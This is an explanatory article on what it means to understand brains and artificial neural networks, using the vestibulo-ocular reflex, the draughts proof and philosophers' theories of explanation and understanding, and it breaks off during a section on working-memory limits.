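# Does understanding a brain or a neural network require a model a person can hold in mind?

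## What do scientists mean when they say they understand a system?

Understanding is one of the aims of science, along with prediction and control, but scientists use the word for several different achievements. Some say they understand a system when they can predict what it will do. Others want to know the mechanism, meaning the parts inside the system and how they produce its behaviour, and others want to be able to reason about the system in their heads. Scientists tend to achieve all three together with a pendulum. With brains and the large artificial neural networks behind present-day AI, they can achieve some without the others, and neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what to aim for. They also disagree about whether such systems have any explanation short enough for one person to hold in mind.

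An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on an output that depends on the total. In the layout Hinton (1992) described in *Scientific American*, the input units hold the raw information, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and the activity of the hidden units behind them depends on those inputs and on the weights. The weights usually start as random numbers, and training sets them, not a programmer. During training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights store what the network has learned from the examples.

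A person can have every weight in a neural network and still not understand how it works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that the trained network has millions of weights. Anyone who has the network can read each weight and compute the activity of each unit for any picture. Yet Lillicrap and Kording wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, and they proposed that scientists look for understanding in the training recipe instead. Missing data might explain why neuroscientists don't understand the brain, since nobody can record everything in it at once, but it can't explain why people don't understand these networks.

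### Prediction, mechanism and intuition

Predictive understanding is being able to say what a system will do, including in new conditions, whether or not one knows why. Mechanistic understanding is knowing what the parts do, how they are organised, and how they produce the system's behaviour. Intuitive understanding is being able to work out in one's head, without full calculation, roughly how the system will respond to a change. Some philosophers of science hold that all understanding requires an ability of this sort.

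A small piece of the nervous system shows the difference. A person who shakes their head while looking at a road sign can still read it, because their eyes turn the opposite way at nearly the same speed. This is the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which runs from the balance organs of the inner ear to the eye muscles. Straka, Zwergal and Cullen (2016), in *Vestibular animal models*, recommend it for connecting neural circuits to behaviour, because it is relatively simple. Researchers describe its strength by the gain, *g*, the speed of the eyes divided by the speed of the head:

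eye velocity = −*g* × head velocity

The minus sign means that the eyes move opposite to the head. At a gain of exactly 1, the image stays still. (*A Dynamical Model of Context Dependencies for the Vestibulo-Ocular Reflex* (Coenen and Sejnowski, 1995) includes the sign in the gain, so its gain is around −1 for distant targets.)

Suppose first that someone knows no anatomy and has only a table of measurements. Some of these could come from *Compensatory eye movements during voluntary head and neck movements* (Izawa and Koda, 2026), which tested five healthy people wearing goggles with a camera and a motion sensor. When an examiner turned the person's head without warning, the eyes started to move a median of 16 milliseconds after the head, with a median gain of 0.94. When people turned their own heads, the delay fell to 4 milliseconds and the gain rose to 1.08. The sample is small and the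 goggles may have slipped a little, but the results agree with earlier work that tracked the eye with magnetic coils. A table covering only the examiner's turns would therefore mispredict voluntary ones. The table would also have to cover lighting, the frequency of the head movement and the distance of the target, all of which affect the gain. *Vestibular Compensation in Unilateral Patients*, for example, reports a gain close to 1 with vision but only about 0.6 to 0.8 in the dark. With enough measurements, someone could use the table to predict the reflex well, at least in conditions near those already measured, without knowing why it behaves as it does.

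The mechanism begins in the semicircular canals, three fluid-filled tubes in each inner ear. When the head turns left, the fluid in the left horizontal canal lags behind and bends the hair cells there, and the nerve fibres from that canal fire faster. Britton and Arshad (2019), in *Vestibular and Multi-Sensory Influences Upon Self-Motion Perception*, describe a path of three neurons, which are a fibre of the vestibular nerve, an interneuron, and a motor neuron that runs to an eye muscle. According to StatPearls, an online medical reference, the signal for a left turn crosses from the left side of the brainstem to the abducens nucleus on the right. Motor neurons there pull the right eye outward, and a linking neuron makes the left eye move with it. The reflex is fast because this chain is so short. Britton and Arshad put the delay at 5 to 6 milliseconds, and StatPearls puts it at 7 to 15.

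The mechanism includes more than the arc of three neurons. During a long, steady rotation, the canal signal fades to about a third of its peak within 3 to 7 seconds, but the eye movements last three to four times as long because a slower, indirect pathway stores the signal and releases it gradually. Circuits in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, adjust the gain. Izawa and Koda suspect that during voluntary turns, a copy of the command to the neck muscles also helps drive the eyes, which would explain the odd rows in the table.

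Intuitive understanding needs only the equation, or even the sentence "the eyes turn as fast as the head, the other way", and none of this anatomy. If disease cuts the gain to 0.2 and the head turns at 100 degrees a second, the eyes make up only 20 of those degrees, so the image slips at 80 degrees a second and the world blurs. Magnifying lenses make the image sweep by faster, so the gain will have to go up. Prisms that swap left and right should bring it down. Britton and Arshad report that the reflex adapts in both ways, and a person can work out the directions in their head.

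### Having one without the others

Someone can use the table to predict eye movements without knowing the mechanism and, once it has rows for darkness, distance and voluntary turns, without much intuition either. Knowing the mechanism may also not be enough to predict the movement fully. Someone who knows the three neurons and their connections can predict which way the eyes will go, but not how far. The same wiring can produce a gain of 1 or 0.6, depending on the strengths of the connections, which the nervous system keeps adjusting.

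One could object that a complete mechanism, strengths included, would yield every prediction. So it would, but by calculation, and the person running the calculation might have no feel for the result. Even in this system the individual neurons are hard to read. Robinson, in *Information Processing to Create Eye Movements*, described cells near the motor neurons of the eye whose firing rate *R* follows

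*R* = *R*₀ + *r*ₚ*Ė*ₚ + *r*ᵥ*Ė*ᵥ + *r*ₛ*Ė*ₛ

Here *R*₀ is a steady background rate, and the three *Ė* terms are commands for eye velocity: one for following a moving target, one from the reflex and one for the quick jumps between targets. The coefficients *r* differ from cell to cell, seemingly at random. The brain spreads the three commands over many cells and recombines them in the right proportions at the motor neurons. A scientist can therefore describe one of these cells exactly and still learn little about what the circuit is for. *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function (1992)* went further and argued that it is futile to explain any real neural network cell by cell. Simple examples from eye movement are limited support for such a broad conclusion, but they do show how explaining a network cell by cell becomes difficult.

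Engineers are used to having intuition about a system without knowing its mechanism. They draw the reflex as a diagram of boxes, each standing for a mathematical operation. One box is an integrator, because the eye muscles need a signal for where the eye should be as well as how fast it should move, so something in the brainstem has to add up velocity over time. Robinson thought such diagrams were very useful for diagnosing disorders but useless as a guide to how neurons do the adding. He also noted that a quite different diagram, which replaces the integrator with a feedback loop containing a model of the eye's mechanics, gives exactly the same output for every input, so nobody could choose between the two by watching eyes move.

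The sentence in the head doesn't always give the right numbers either. It overstates the gain in the dark, and it fails altogether when a person turns to look at something new. Straka and colleagues report that the brain then weakens or suppresses the reflex, which would otherwise drag the eyes back. Someone who knows the sentence still has intuitive understanding, since that requires only a rough answer about the effect of a change, but their predictions would be much less accurate than the table's.

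### Repairing and building

It is hard to check directly whether someone understands a system, so scientists often use a practical test instead, such as whether the person can repair it. Michele Basso, a neuroscientist at UCLA, told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, that understanding something means being able to explain it, predict it and, perhaps most importantly, take it apart and get it working again. *What does it mean to understand the brain?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2022) includes her answer and eight others.

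*Vestibulocochlear implant (VCI) modulation improves mid and high frequency vestibulo-ocular reflex (VOR)* (Vermorken, van Boxel and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent test of this kind on the reflex, in nine patients with severe loss of balance function in both ears. Each had an implant in one ear, with an electrode for each of the three canals and a sensor that turned head velocity into changes in the strength of the current. A constant current did not help. When the current varied with head velocity, six of the nine improved markedly. In a rotating chair, their median gain for turns towards the implant rose from between 0.09 and 0.20 with the device off to as high as 0.82. Their gain for turns away from the implant did not improve. The other three patients, whose eyes had moved only weakly when the team first tried out the electrodes, did not improve to any useful extent. The designers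 had to know that the nerve's signal represents head velocity, but not what the brainstem does with the signal afterwards. A successful repair is therefore good evidence that someone understands the broken part, but much weaker evidence that they understand the rest of the system.

The other test of understanding a system is whether someone can build it. Joe Paton, of the Champalimaud Centre for the Unknown in Lisbon, called this the litmus test for the brain, and allowed that the builder might leave out much of the biological detail. The physicist Richard Feynman's version, "what I cannot create, I do not understand", is often quoted in these discussions. But people can build something that does the same job in a different way. Vermorken and colleagues compare the reflex to video stabilisation in a camera. An engineer who designs a stabiliser understands the problem of keeping an image still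 without having learned anything about neurons.

Training further weakens the link between building a system and understanding it. Robinson described a small network with two inputs standing for canals, two outputs standing for motor neurons, and freely connected hidden units between them. Training changed the weights until the error, the slip of the image on the retina, was negligible. The trained hidden units carried mixtures of eye velocity and eye position, much like the integrator cells that physiologists record, so the network passed the building test rather well. But its makers had supplied only the units, the error and the rule for changing the weights, and they could have obtained the same network without knowing how it integrates. Robinson also had no technique for finding out whether the brain's own circuit works like the model.

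### Marr's levels of analysis

A person's understanding of a system can also be good for answering one question about it and poor for answering another. The best-known way of sorting these questions comes from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who held in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* that the nervous system needs explaining at four nearly independent levels. Neuroscientists now generally use three: what problem the system solves, what algorithm (a step-by-step procedure) it uses, and what physical parts carry out the algorithm. According to Poggio, the scheme grew out of long conversations in the spring of 1976. He and Werner Reichardt had earlier divided the study of the fly's visual system into cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour, and Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with "computation". The change matters because describing the computation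 explains what an animal's behaviour is for, not just what the animal does.

The reflex has to keep the image still on the retina while the head moves. The algorithm takes head velocity, reverses its sign, scales it, and adds it up over time to find the position the eye must hold. The physical parts are the canals, the neurons and the muscles. A camera's stabiliser solves the same problem, perhaps with some of the same algorithm, but has none of the same parts. Prediction, mechanism and intuition concern what a person can do with the answers, so they do not match these levels one to one. Someone may grasp the problem intuitively but have only a table for the neurons.

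Ehud Ahissar, of the Weizmann Institute, objects to the whole approach. He says that treating brains as machines for solving known tasks misleads more than it helps, because brains evolved as their owners stayed alive and nobody set them tasks. The objection is weak for the reflex, because a gain near 1 that readjusts to new lenses fits the stated problem very closely. It is stronger for something like decision-making, where no one can state the problem nearly as exactly.

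### What neuroscientists answer

The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025) includes the views of twelve scientists, Ahissar among them. With the nine from 2022, that makes twenty-one answers. The earlier group had all given seminars at the centre, so the answers show a range of opinion but not how common each opinion is.

Several scientists wanted an explanation of the mechanism. Anne Churchland of UCLA said that understanding decision-making means knowing which parts of the brain take part, how and when they communicate, what they compute and how. Sarah Ruediger of the University of California, San Francisco, thought her field could already record from neurons and disturb them but lacked a formal description of the computation that would explain why a given disturbance changes behaviour. Dileep George of DeepMind and Vicarious AI wanted a system with human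 flexibility and common sense, along with a detailed map from that system to the brain's circuits.

Arjun Bharioke, of the Institute of Molecular and Clinical Ophthalmology in Basel, said he would be happy if he could look at a group of neurons and their connections, make a good guess about what one neuron would do, and then test it, but that a replica would not satisfy him. Zahid Padamsey of the University of Edinburgh also wanted prediction, but "using as few parameters as possible". He said a supercomputer that simulated every atom of a brain might predict its activity accurately, but we would still understand nothing because the model would be far too complicated. He thought understanding increases as the number of parameters falls, as long as the model does not lose too much predictive value.

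Others cared more about practical use. Ben Hayden of the University of Minnesota said that if an intervention made addiction, depression or anxiety 2% less of a burden for 10% of the population, it would not much matter whether anyone understood the brain. Peter Dayan of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics expected that a coarse, partly inaccurate model could be good enough for most of his own questions but still leave a colleague dissatisfied. Many doubted that complete understanding would ever be reached. Botond Roska, also in Basel, pointed out that even after the circuits were explained, each cell, gene and protein would still need explaining.

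Emily Murphy, a law professor at the University of California's Hastings College, asked what the understanding is for. She said we already understand the brainstem well enough to define death, but we do not understand consciousness as well. She did not expect any single human brain to understand something so complex, and wondered how people could express their collective knowledge in a form that anyone could comprehend.

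## Do philosophers of science think an explanation must be graspable?

Philosophers of science disagree. In the middle of the twentieth century, the leading view was that an explanation can be good even if nobody can follow it. Since about 2000, a growing number of philosophers have argued that science aims at understanding, and that understanding requires a person who can use the explanation. The ancient Greeks had a similar idea. On Jonathan Lear's reading of Aristotle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has *episteme*, often translated as "knowledge", only if they grasp a thing's cause.

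Two cases help to compare the accounts, because each has a correct answer that nobody can read through. The first is a trained neural network that labels a photograph "cat". A complete explanation of why it did so would give the brightness of every pixel, the value of every weight and all the arithmetic. That is too many premises for a person to survey. Checking ten million of the multiplications, at one a second, would take about four months without sleep. The second case is the game of draughts, or checkers. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, after computers had worked on the problem, with breaks, since 1989. The explanation has few premises, since the rules fit on a page, but far too many steps for a person to follow.

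### Deriving an event from laws

Carl Hempel gave the account that most later philosophers have argued with. He held that scientists explain an event by deriving a description of it from general laws and the particular circumstances. *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Wesley Salmon's history of the debate, sets out the form of such an argument, which on one line is

*C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₖ and *L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ᵣ, therefore *E*

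Each *C* describes a circumstance, each *L* is a law, and *E* describes the event. Hempel called this the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965) gives the example of a copper rod that gets longer. Copper rods lengthen when heated, this rod is copper, and someone heated it, so it lengthened.

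Hempel knew that people also use "explain" to mean making something plain to somebody. He mentions a man who was puzzled that his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter, until he heard that the set stood under the thermostat. Such an account may satisfy one person and baffle another. Hempel thought psychologists should study that, as Jean Piaget had studied what children accept as proof, but he wanted a concept of explanation that did not refer to people at all. He modeled it on mathematical proof, which can be sound even if a beginner finds it unintelligible.

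It follows that an explanation nobody can take in as a whole is still an explanation. Draughts fits Hempel's comparison exactly, because the computers produced a proof. The network's arithmetic fits it too, if the rules its units follow count as laws.

Hempel also insisted on being clear about what needs explaining, which affects how long an explanation has to be. Suppose someone heats the copper rod and stretches it at the same time. Either fact, with the law that covers it, completely explains why the rod got longer, but explaining why it got longer by a particular amount takes both facts and a law for their joint effect. Nobody could explain every aspect of a concrete event such as the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD, because it has endlessly many aspects. Similarly, "Why did the network say cat and not dog?" might have a much shorter answer than "Why was its score for cat exactly 0.9312?"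 A request to explain the whole network, or the whole brain, has no definite answer until someone says which facts about it they mean.

Hempel did connect his model to understanding in one place, though he left the connection undeveloped. He wrote that the derivation shows the event "was to be expected", and that in this sense we understand why it happened. This is the weakest part of his account. A falling barometer gives good grounds for expecting a storm, but someone who knows only that barometers fall before storms does not understand why the storm came. The difficulty is worse with the network. Its owner can already run it and see "cat" on the screen, so a printout of the arithmetic gives them no better reason to expect that label. Hu (2021) argues that Hempel could consistently have made understanding the goal of explanation, and that doing so would have helped him with some of the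 classic objections to his model.

### Many facts from few

Michael Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, used the barometer example against Hempel and then tried to supply what Hempel's account lacked. He agreed that explanation should be objective, but denied that this was a reason to ignore understanding. He thought understanding could be both psychological and objective, as rationality is. Whether a belief is rational is a question about someone's mind, but a belief that is rational on given evidence is rational for anybody.

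Friedman held that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people must take as given. His example was the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. If physicists could derive from it only the law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, they would have swapped one brute fact for another. But from the same laws of mechanics they can also derive how fast gases diffuse, how much heat they absorb, how planets orbit and how stones fall, so people now have to accept one fact where they once had to accept many. The facts left over can be as strange as quantum mechanics, because Friedman rejected the idea that scientists explain things by relating them to what is familiar. People are familiar with their refrigerators and mostly don't understand them, and physicists explain the familiar behaviour of light by the much less familiar behaviour of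 electromagnetic waves.

The hard part is counting. Anyone can turn four laws into one by writing "and" between them. Friedman's answer was to count only statements that people could accept independently, meaning roughly that sufficient grounds for accepting one are not already sufficient grounds for accepting the other. A statement is atomic if nobody can split it into parts that are independently acceptable in this sense. The count for a set of laws *A*, written K-card(*A*), is the smallest number of atomic statements that are together equivalent to *A*. A law *S* then explains one of its consequences if, taking *A* to be all the consequences of *S* that people could accept independently of it,

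K-card(*A* ∪ {*S*}) < K-card(*A*)

To explain any laws, *S* must lower the number of laws counted when it is added. Four laws joined by "and" still count as four, so the joined statement explains none of them.

Friedman wrote about laws, but if one stretches his definition to cover the network, the list of weights fails in the same way. Anyone can read each weight from the file without knowing the others, so the list is ten million separate facts joined by "and". The definition therefore gives a reason why a complete list leaves people dissatisfied, but it also rejects explanations that scientists accept. Philip Kitcher pointed out in 1976 that many good explanations combine several laws that scientists can establish separately. The rules of draughts, which a player can learn one at a time, would fail too. Friedman's informal idea is more generous to the weights, because they settle the network's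 answer to every possible photograph. There are vastly more than ten million possible photographs, so anyone who accepts the weights has fewer separate facts to accept than someone with a list of answers. The rules of draughts reduce the number of separate facts much further. Neither the definition nor the informal idea counts the steps between the premises and the conclusion, and those steps make the draughts result impossible to follow.

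In his own theory, Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead of facts. He wrote in 1989 that scientists understand nature better when they can account for many different things with "the same patterns of derivation again and again" (quoted in J. D. Trout, *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, 2002). He added that knowing a theory involves internalising its patterns, as students do when they learn to solve problems in mechanics. A person therefore has to be able to learn the patterns, but does not have to be able to read every derivation that uses them.

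The pattern for draughts takes a minute to learn. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent, and otherwise a draw. The computers in effect applied this rule an enormous number of times. Someone who has learned it knows what kind of fact the draw is and how to check it, but doesn't know what about draughts makes the sides so evenly matched. The network also repeats one pattern, in which a unit multiplies, adds and passes on the result. Kitcher required a good pattern to restrict what can fit into it, but this one would fit a network that recognises speech just as well as one that recognises cats.

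### Causes and mechanisms

Another response to the barometer is to require that an explanation give causes. A drop in air pressure causes both the storm and the barometer's fall, and the barometer doesn't affect the storm. Salmon developed this view. In a 1984 passage that Trout quotes, he wrote that to understand the world "we must expose its inner workings". Unlike Friedman, he distinguished the explanation itself from anyone's state of mind. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *What's a SOU Worth?* (2010), one of the first things he did with new students was to rid them of the idea that explanation is merely psychological. The neuroscientist Jessica Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), quotes two of his reasons. People may feel satisfied with a defective explanation or dissatisfied with a legitimate one.

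By 1989 Salmon had become more permissive. He thought people could improve their understanding by learning about hidden mechanisms, organising what they know under fewer assumptions, or filling in a missing piece of information. He did not think any of these was the one true function of explanation.

Neuroscientists know the causal view mostly through Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver's *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). They defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce some change from a starting condition to a final one. When one neuron signals to another, for instance, the entities include vesicles, transmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include releasing, diffusing and binding. Biologists stop adding detail at whatever level their field treats as basic, and they often work with a schema, a shortened description whose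 gaps they know how to fill. Machamer, Darden and Craver thought that describing a mechanism makes a phenomenon intelligible, but that a description of how something might work can do this even if the thing actually works some other way.

On this view, the explanation of the network's answer is the units, the connections, the weights and what they do, however many there are. Whether anyone can survey them all depends on people's abilities and doesn't affect whether they are the explanation. Likewise, the chain of three neurons in the previous section's eye-movement reflex is a schema, and the full mechanism includes the different coefficients of every cell. The view fits draughts badly, because nothing causes perfect play to end in a draw and so there is no mechanism to find. That could matter for networks too, because some questions about them concern the computation and would have the same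 answer on any hardware.

In a later book that Thompson quotes, Craver granted that scientists enjoy understanding things but warned that this pleasure is often "indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

### The feeling of understanding

Trout argued for the same warning with evidence from psychology. When an explanation feels right, scientists and laypeople take the feeling as a sign that they can stop looking. Trout argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and that much of it comes from two well-known biases.

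Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as whether he would meet Mao. Weeks or months afterwards, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher chances than they had to outcomes they believed had happened, and lower chances to outcomes they believed had not. After three to six months, 84% of them showed this hindsight bias. Scientists who explain a result also know how it came out, so they may well overrate how clearly their explanation leads to it.

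The other is overconfidence. Fischhoff and two colleagues asked people which causes of death are most frequent in the United States, and what odds they would put on being right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time. Physicists, economists and demographers showed the same bias within their own subjects.

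None of these people were judging a scientific explanation, so Trout had to assume that the results carry over. He saw no reason to expect otherwise, and the history of science supports him. Ptolemy was sure that the Earth was at the centre of the universe, and Paracelsus that he had found a universal medicine. People can also learn without any feeling of understanding. Listeners who had heard a set of words over several days recognised them faster in the original voices than in new ones, although they didn't know they had learned anything about the voices.

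Trout judges an explanation by its accuracy. He describes scientific models as stores of explanatory information that outlast the impressions in any scientist's mind, so a correct model explains just as well even if no one can grasp it as a whole. Scientists mostly rely on textbooks and one another, and Trout doubts that even they could fit a phenomenon into science as a whole, as some of Salmon's remarks seem to require.

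### Intelligibility as a skill

Henk de Regt replied in 2004 with *Discussion Note*, which accepted Trout's challenge to everyone who appeals to understanding and defended a kind of understanding that depends on people but is still relevant to knowledge. He and Dennis Dieks gave the details in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003, published in *Synthese* in 2005). They proposed that scientists can understand a phenomenon only through a theory that is intelligible to them, and they gave a criterion for intelligibility. A theory *T* is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences of *T* without performing exact calculations". This wording is from de Regt's later book, as quoted in the review *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

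Their example is a gas heated in a closed container of fixed size. Heat makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder. They also hit the walls more often, because they cross the container in less time. Pressure is the effect of all these hits, so it rises. The University of Calgary's *The Kinetic-Molecular Theory Explains the Behavior of Gases, Part I* teaches the same reasoning to chemistry students. The reasoning is short, uses no numbers, and also works for new cases. If someone pushes in a piston and keeps the temperature steady, the molecules have less far to travel, so they hit the walls more often and the pressure rises.

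The exact calculation looks like this in the simplified version of Eastern Illinois University's *Kinetic Theory of Gases*. Imagine a cube with sides of length *L* that holds *N* molecules of mass *m*, all moving at speed *v*, with a third of them going back and forth between one pair of walls. Each of these molecules returns to the same wall after a time 2*L*/*v* and changes its momentum by 2*mv* when it bounces, so its average force on the wall is *mv*²/*L*. Multiplying by *N*/3 molecules and dividing by the wall's area, *L*², gives the pressure *P*. Since the volume *V* is *L*³,

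*PV* = ⅓*Nmv*²

The speed appears twice in the equation because faster molecules hit both harder and more often, which are the two reasons in the verbal argument. The equation also gives the size of the effect. Temperature on the absolute scale is proportional to *v*², so heating the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by 10%, while the speed rises by about 5%. A person could work all of this out from the equation alone, but with the verbal argument they would know which way the pressure will go before calculating anything.

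What makes a theory intelligible depends partly on who uses it. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin thought that physicists understood a subject if they could make a mechanical model of it, a standard that quantum theory later could not meet. De Regt and Dieks regard causal mechanisms and unification as different tools for seeing a theory's consequences, and they don't think either must always be the right one. Their view faces a difficulty because intelligibility can mean more than one thing. Christiaan Huygens could follow Newton's theory of gravity and calculate with it, but he found attraction across empty space unacceptable. If being able to see a theory's consequences is what counts, Newton's theory was intelligible to him despite this objection.

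Intelligibility in this sense is an ability, so much of Trout's criticism doesn't apply to it. An examiner can ask what happens to the pressure if half the gas leaks out, and someone who merely feels that they understand molecules will not reliably give the right answer. Petri Ylikoski similarly says in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* that people show their understanding by controlling a thing or, if they can't reach it, by anticipating how it will behave. Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that de Regt had misread him, and that he had never called understanding irrelevant but had attacked only counterfeit understanding. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* notes that both of them identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions.

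They still disagree about truth, because someone can be skilled at using a false theory. One of Trout's examples, in *Start Making Sense*, is the old belief that disease comes from miasma, or foul air. A doctor who knew that theory well could work out without calculation that draining a marsh would make a town healthier, and would often have been right, though the theory worked badly for cholera, which spreads in water. De Regt accepts that a false theory can provide understanding. In de Regt (2015), *Scientific understanding*, the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility, not truth, although he also expects explanations to fit the evidence and be consistent. The examiner's questions therefore test both whether someone can see what their theory implies and whether those implications are true.

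De Regt and Dieks's criterion applies to theories, not to single derivations, so it does not automatically rule out understanding through a correct explanation that nobody can survey. Strong draughts players can often see at a glance who is ahead, and many suspected that perfect play leads to a draw long before the proof. The theory of the game is therefore intelligible to them, and the criterion does not require the proof to be intelligible too. With the network, anyone can see that raising a positive weight makes a unit respond more strongly to the input it multiplies, but this is only a theory of units. Nobody can look at ten million weights and see that the network will call a fox a cat, so if the weights are the only theory available, scientists do not understand why it does. However, the criterion is stated with "if", not "only if", so there may be other ways to make a theory intelligible.

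Thompson applies the distinction between a theory and a phenomenon to neuroscience. She thinks Lillicrap and Kording are talking about understanding a theory when they require that any meaningful understanding of a network fit into something like a textbook. For her, the main aim is to understand the phenomenon. She would treat the theory's intelligibility as a weighted constraint, which scientists should care about but can trade away. She also expects this trade-off to get easier, because researchers are developing tools and concepts that make neural networks more intelligible.

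### Having a correct explanation

Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa both doubt that understanding needs a theory of its own. In *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013), Strevens holds that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. He takes understanding a theory, which de Regt and Dieks describe, to be the ability to use the theory to build or follow explanations. He treats grasping as a basic mental act that connects a person more closely to an explanation than knowing that it is true.

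On this view, a network's arithmetic explains its answer, but no one understands the answer because no one grasps the arithmetic. Strevens's theory of explanation offers some hope, because an explanation may not need all of the arithmetic. In *Depth* (2008), he asks scientists to take a full causal account of an event and remove every detail they can, or make it less specific, as long as what remains still implies the event. An explanation of gas pressure therefore leaves out the exact path of each molecule. If thousands of a network's weights could be different without changing its answer from "cat" to "dog", the explanation leaves out their exact values too. What remains might still be too long to grasp, and philosophers can't settle this without looking at networks.

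In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), Khalifa treats understanding as a matter of degree. Someone has minimal understanding if they believe that one thing explains another and are approximately right. Their understanding improves as they grasp more of the correct explanations and how these fit together, and as their grasp comes closer to scientific knowledge, which requires comparing the explanation with its rivals. On this account, nobody has to grasp a whole explanation to have some understanding, and a scientist who has worked out one part of a network understands it better than a scientist who has worked out none of it.

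Khalifa's minimum for understanding is very low. A person who believes only that the network output "cat" because of its weights is right, and so has some understanding. Most people would say this person has barely begun to understand the network. Khalifa can agree, since he treats this as the bottom of a scale, but then almost everything of interest depends on the rest of the scale. Khalifa and Strevens also both describe understanding in a single person, which is a problem when each member of a team grasps one part of a long explanation.

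### Useful falsehoods

Most explanations that people can grasp are not strictly true. The gas calculation above treats every molecule as moving at the same speed and ignores the molecules' size and the forces between them. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), calls such simplifications felicitous falsehoods and argues that they help people understand because the way they are false highlights something the real system shares. Rosmond (2025), in *Can Scientific Understanding Be Achieved Without Explanation?*, discusses Elgin's use of the ideal gas law as an example. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), argues that scientists idealise everywhere and don't intend to put all the details back later. Because the world is complicated and people have limited minds, scientists pick out causal patterns that matter for their purposes and ignore the rest. She concludes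 that science aims at understanding more than at truth.

On this view, a complete and correct explanation that no one can hold in mind may do less for science than a simple one that is wrong in places. The ideal gas law, for example, is accurate to well within 1% for air at ordinary temperature and pressure. But the theory behind it leaves out the attraction between molecules that turns a real gas to liquid when it is cooled enough, so it never predicts that change. A student who knew only this theory would not know that anything was missing.

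Strevens explains differently why the falsehood is useful. He thinks the point of saying that the molecules do not attract one another is that their attraction makes no difference to the pressure in this case. That is nearly true of warm air but false of a gas about to condense. If Strevens is right, people understand the gas through a truth that physicists use the model to express indirectly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* surveys the wider dispute about whether understanding has to be true, or "factive".

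Whoever is right about gases, physicists could compare the simple theory with the exact behaviour of real gases, and knew where it failed. The claim that a network recognises cats by their ears is false, though graspable and perhaps useful, and anyone who makes it needs to find out which photographs it holds for. Without that check, Trout's warning about the feeling of understanding applies in full.

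### Understanding as compression

Daniel Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as compression* (2019), comes closest to treating shortness itself as what matters for understanding. Roughly, he holds that one person understands a thing better than another if they can produce more useful information about it from an accurate representation that takes less space. He measures space by description length, the number of bits needed to write the representation down. His view has something in common with Friedman's wish for fewer brute facts, and with the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey's wish to predict the brain with as few parameters as possible.

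Wilkenfeld therefore gives a different reason for being dissatisfied with a list of weights. Most accounts that require a graspable explanation do so because people have limited memories. Someone who could memorise ten million weights and run the network in their head would satisfy Strevens, and might satisfy de Regt and Dieks. For Wilkenfeld, that person would still understand the network less well than someone who could get the same information from a single page.

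Draughts is a harder case for Wilkenfeld. The rules are an extremely short representation from which every fact about perfect play follows, yet a beginner who has just read them understands the game much less than the world champion, who has the same rules. Wilkenfeld therefore counts what people can actually produce from a representation as well as its length, and the champion can produce more, such as a judgement of who is winning. But the champion has probably stored thousands of positions and plans to do this, so better understanding has come with a longer description. Compression also can't be enough without a condition on usefulness, because a computer can compress a telephone directory without anyone understanding it better.

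Thompson's doubts about intelligible theories apply here too. She quotes a comparison of a fixed preference for simplicity to a thermometer stuck at zero, which cannot indicate the temperature. Wilkenfeld partly avoids this objection because he requires the short representation to be accurate. If a brain or a network has no accurate short description, on his account nobody can understand it very well, even someone with unlimited memory.

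## How much can one person hold in mind, and can paper, computers or colleagues hold the rest?

According to *The Magical Mystery Four*, young adults can hold 3 to 5 meaningful items in the central store of working memory, where people keep the information they are using. But to understand a system, a person has to hold its parts in mind and also see how they affect one another.

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested how many variables people can relate to one another at once. They asked 30 people to complete sentences describing bar graphs of made-up data. The participants were staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, who read this kind of data regularly.

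The graphs showed interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and prefer them more strongly when the cakes are carrot than when they are chocolate. Going by how much people like each cake, the size of this two-way interaction is a difference between differences:

(fresh carrot − frozen carrot) − (fresh chocolate − frozen chocolate)

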